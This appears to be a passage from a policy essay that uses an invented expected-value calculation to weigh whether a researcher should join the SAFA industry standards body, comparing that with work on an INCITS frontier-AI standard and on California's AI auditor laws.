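A simple calculation can help her see what her decision depends on. The numbers are invented, and the units of value are arbitrary.

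Suppose she wants SAFA to adopt a safeguard, such as mandatory testing before internal use, and values its adoption at 40. She thinks joining would raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points compared with someone else taking the seat. The expected benefit is 10% of 40, or 4.

She also worries that her name would help persuade legislators that they don't need to act. She values a good law at 100 and thinks joining would raise the chance of losing it by 3 percentage points, an expected loss of 3. She values the time joining would take at 0.5. The net expected value of joining is therefore 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5.

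Joining would come out worse by 1.5 if it raised the chance of losing the law by 5 points instead of 3. The two options are equal at 3.5 points. Nobody can tell a 3-point effect from a 3.5-point effect on the chance of a law, so the result at 3 points is effectively a tie.

| Assumption | Safeguard | Law | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | +4 | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Joining costs 5 points on the law | +4 | −5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
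| Joining adds only 5 points on the safeguard | +2 | −3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| The law would contain the safeguard anyway | +2.9 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| She campaigns for the law, cutting the loss to 1 point | +4 | −1 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

The fourth row avoids counting the same safeguard twice. If the law would require the safeguard, getting it into SAFA's standard adds nothing when the law passes. Suppose the law has a 30% chance if she stays out and a 27% chance if she joins, and the safeguard has no chance at SAFA without her. Her 10-point influence then matters only in the 73% of cases without a law, so it is worth about 2.9 instead of 4, and joining is slightly worse than staying out because it lowers the law's chance by 3 points.

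The last row shows why she should bargain hard for the right to speak. If continuing to argue publicly for the law cuts the expected loss from 3 to 1, she gains 2 units. To gain as much through influence inside SAFA, she would need to raise the chance of the safeguard by another 5 percentage points. Getting a sentence added to an agreement is probably easier than winning that much extra influence over three of the world's largest AI developers.

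She also needs to ask which laws she might help displace by joining SAFA. In September President Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", according to Hindustan Times. A strict federal law therefore seems unlikely in the near future whether or not she joins, so she has little chance of displacing one now. State laws are more at risk, since companies could cite SAFA as a reason for states to hold back. The risk of displacing a federal law could grow after a serious accident, when Congress might be ready to act and the companies could point to SAFA as an existing alternative.

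The sum leaves out some effects that could be large. She might learn something at SAFA that improves her later work, or become reluctant to criticise the people she works with there. Any number she put on these effects would be an even wilder guess than the others.

### Other uses for the same time

A total above zero means only that joining is better than doing nothing with the same hours. She could instead spend those hours on a formal standard or on carrying out state law, and neither requires her to lend her name to the companies.

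In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which writes American standards, began work on a formal standard for frontier AI risk. INCITS is accredited by the American National Standards Institute, whose rules require it to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part. It must also release the draft for public comment, try to resolve objections, and let people appeal if they think the process was unfair. SAFA could adopt similar rules, but nobody has reported that it will.

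The formal route favours companies that can afford to send people, as in Europe, and standards often take years to write. A standard that describes how to test 2026 models could be out of date by the time it is published. A standard would probably work better if it set lasting duties, such as who must see test results and what a company must do after a failure, and left the choice of tests to documents that the committee can update quickly.

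Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her work at INCITS would raise the chance of a safeguard worth 40 by only 4 percentage points. That is worth 1.6, or 1.1 after subtracting 0.5 for her time. If the formal standard doesn't displace any law, this beats the first estimate for SAFA, even though she has less than half as much influence at INCITS. It doesn't beat the estimate for SAFA on terms that let her campaign for the law. A formal standard could also displace law, but legislators are used to writing laws that refer to such standards.

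California offers more immediate work, having enacted SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by such organisations some protection in lawsuits, which shows how much money could depend on who does the checking. AB 1405, as first introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

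These laws directly affect SAFA's reported job of setting qualifications for auditors. If California requires real independence, SAFA will find it hard to approve an auditor that the state would reject, but if the state requires little, everybody may end up using SAFA's qualifications. Someone who cares mainly about auditors' independence might therefore do more good by helping the state than by advising the companies.

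When a California agency writes regulations, it must normally give the public at least 45 days to comment and explain in writing why it rejected an objection. A good comment might take twenty hours, compared with perhaps several hours a week for an advisory seat. The agency can still reject a good argument, and companies will send comments too, but a researcher who comments gets an answer on the record without negotiating for it.

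She can do more than one of these, because much of the work is the same. A list of questions that an auditor must be free to investigate is equally useful to INCITS, California, the companies hiring auditors under the White House accord, and SAFA. If she publishes it before the end of December, the first auditors can use it when they negotiate their contracts, and SAFA's founders can use it without putting her name on their website.
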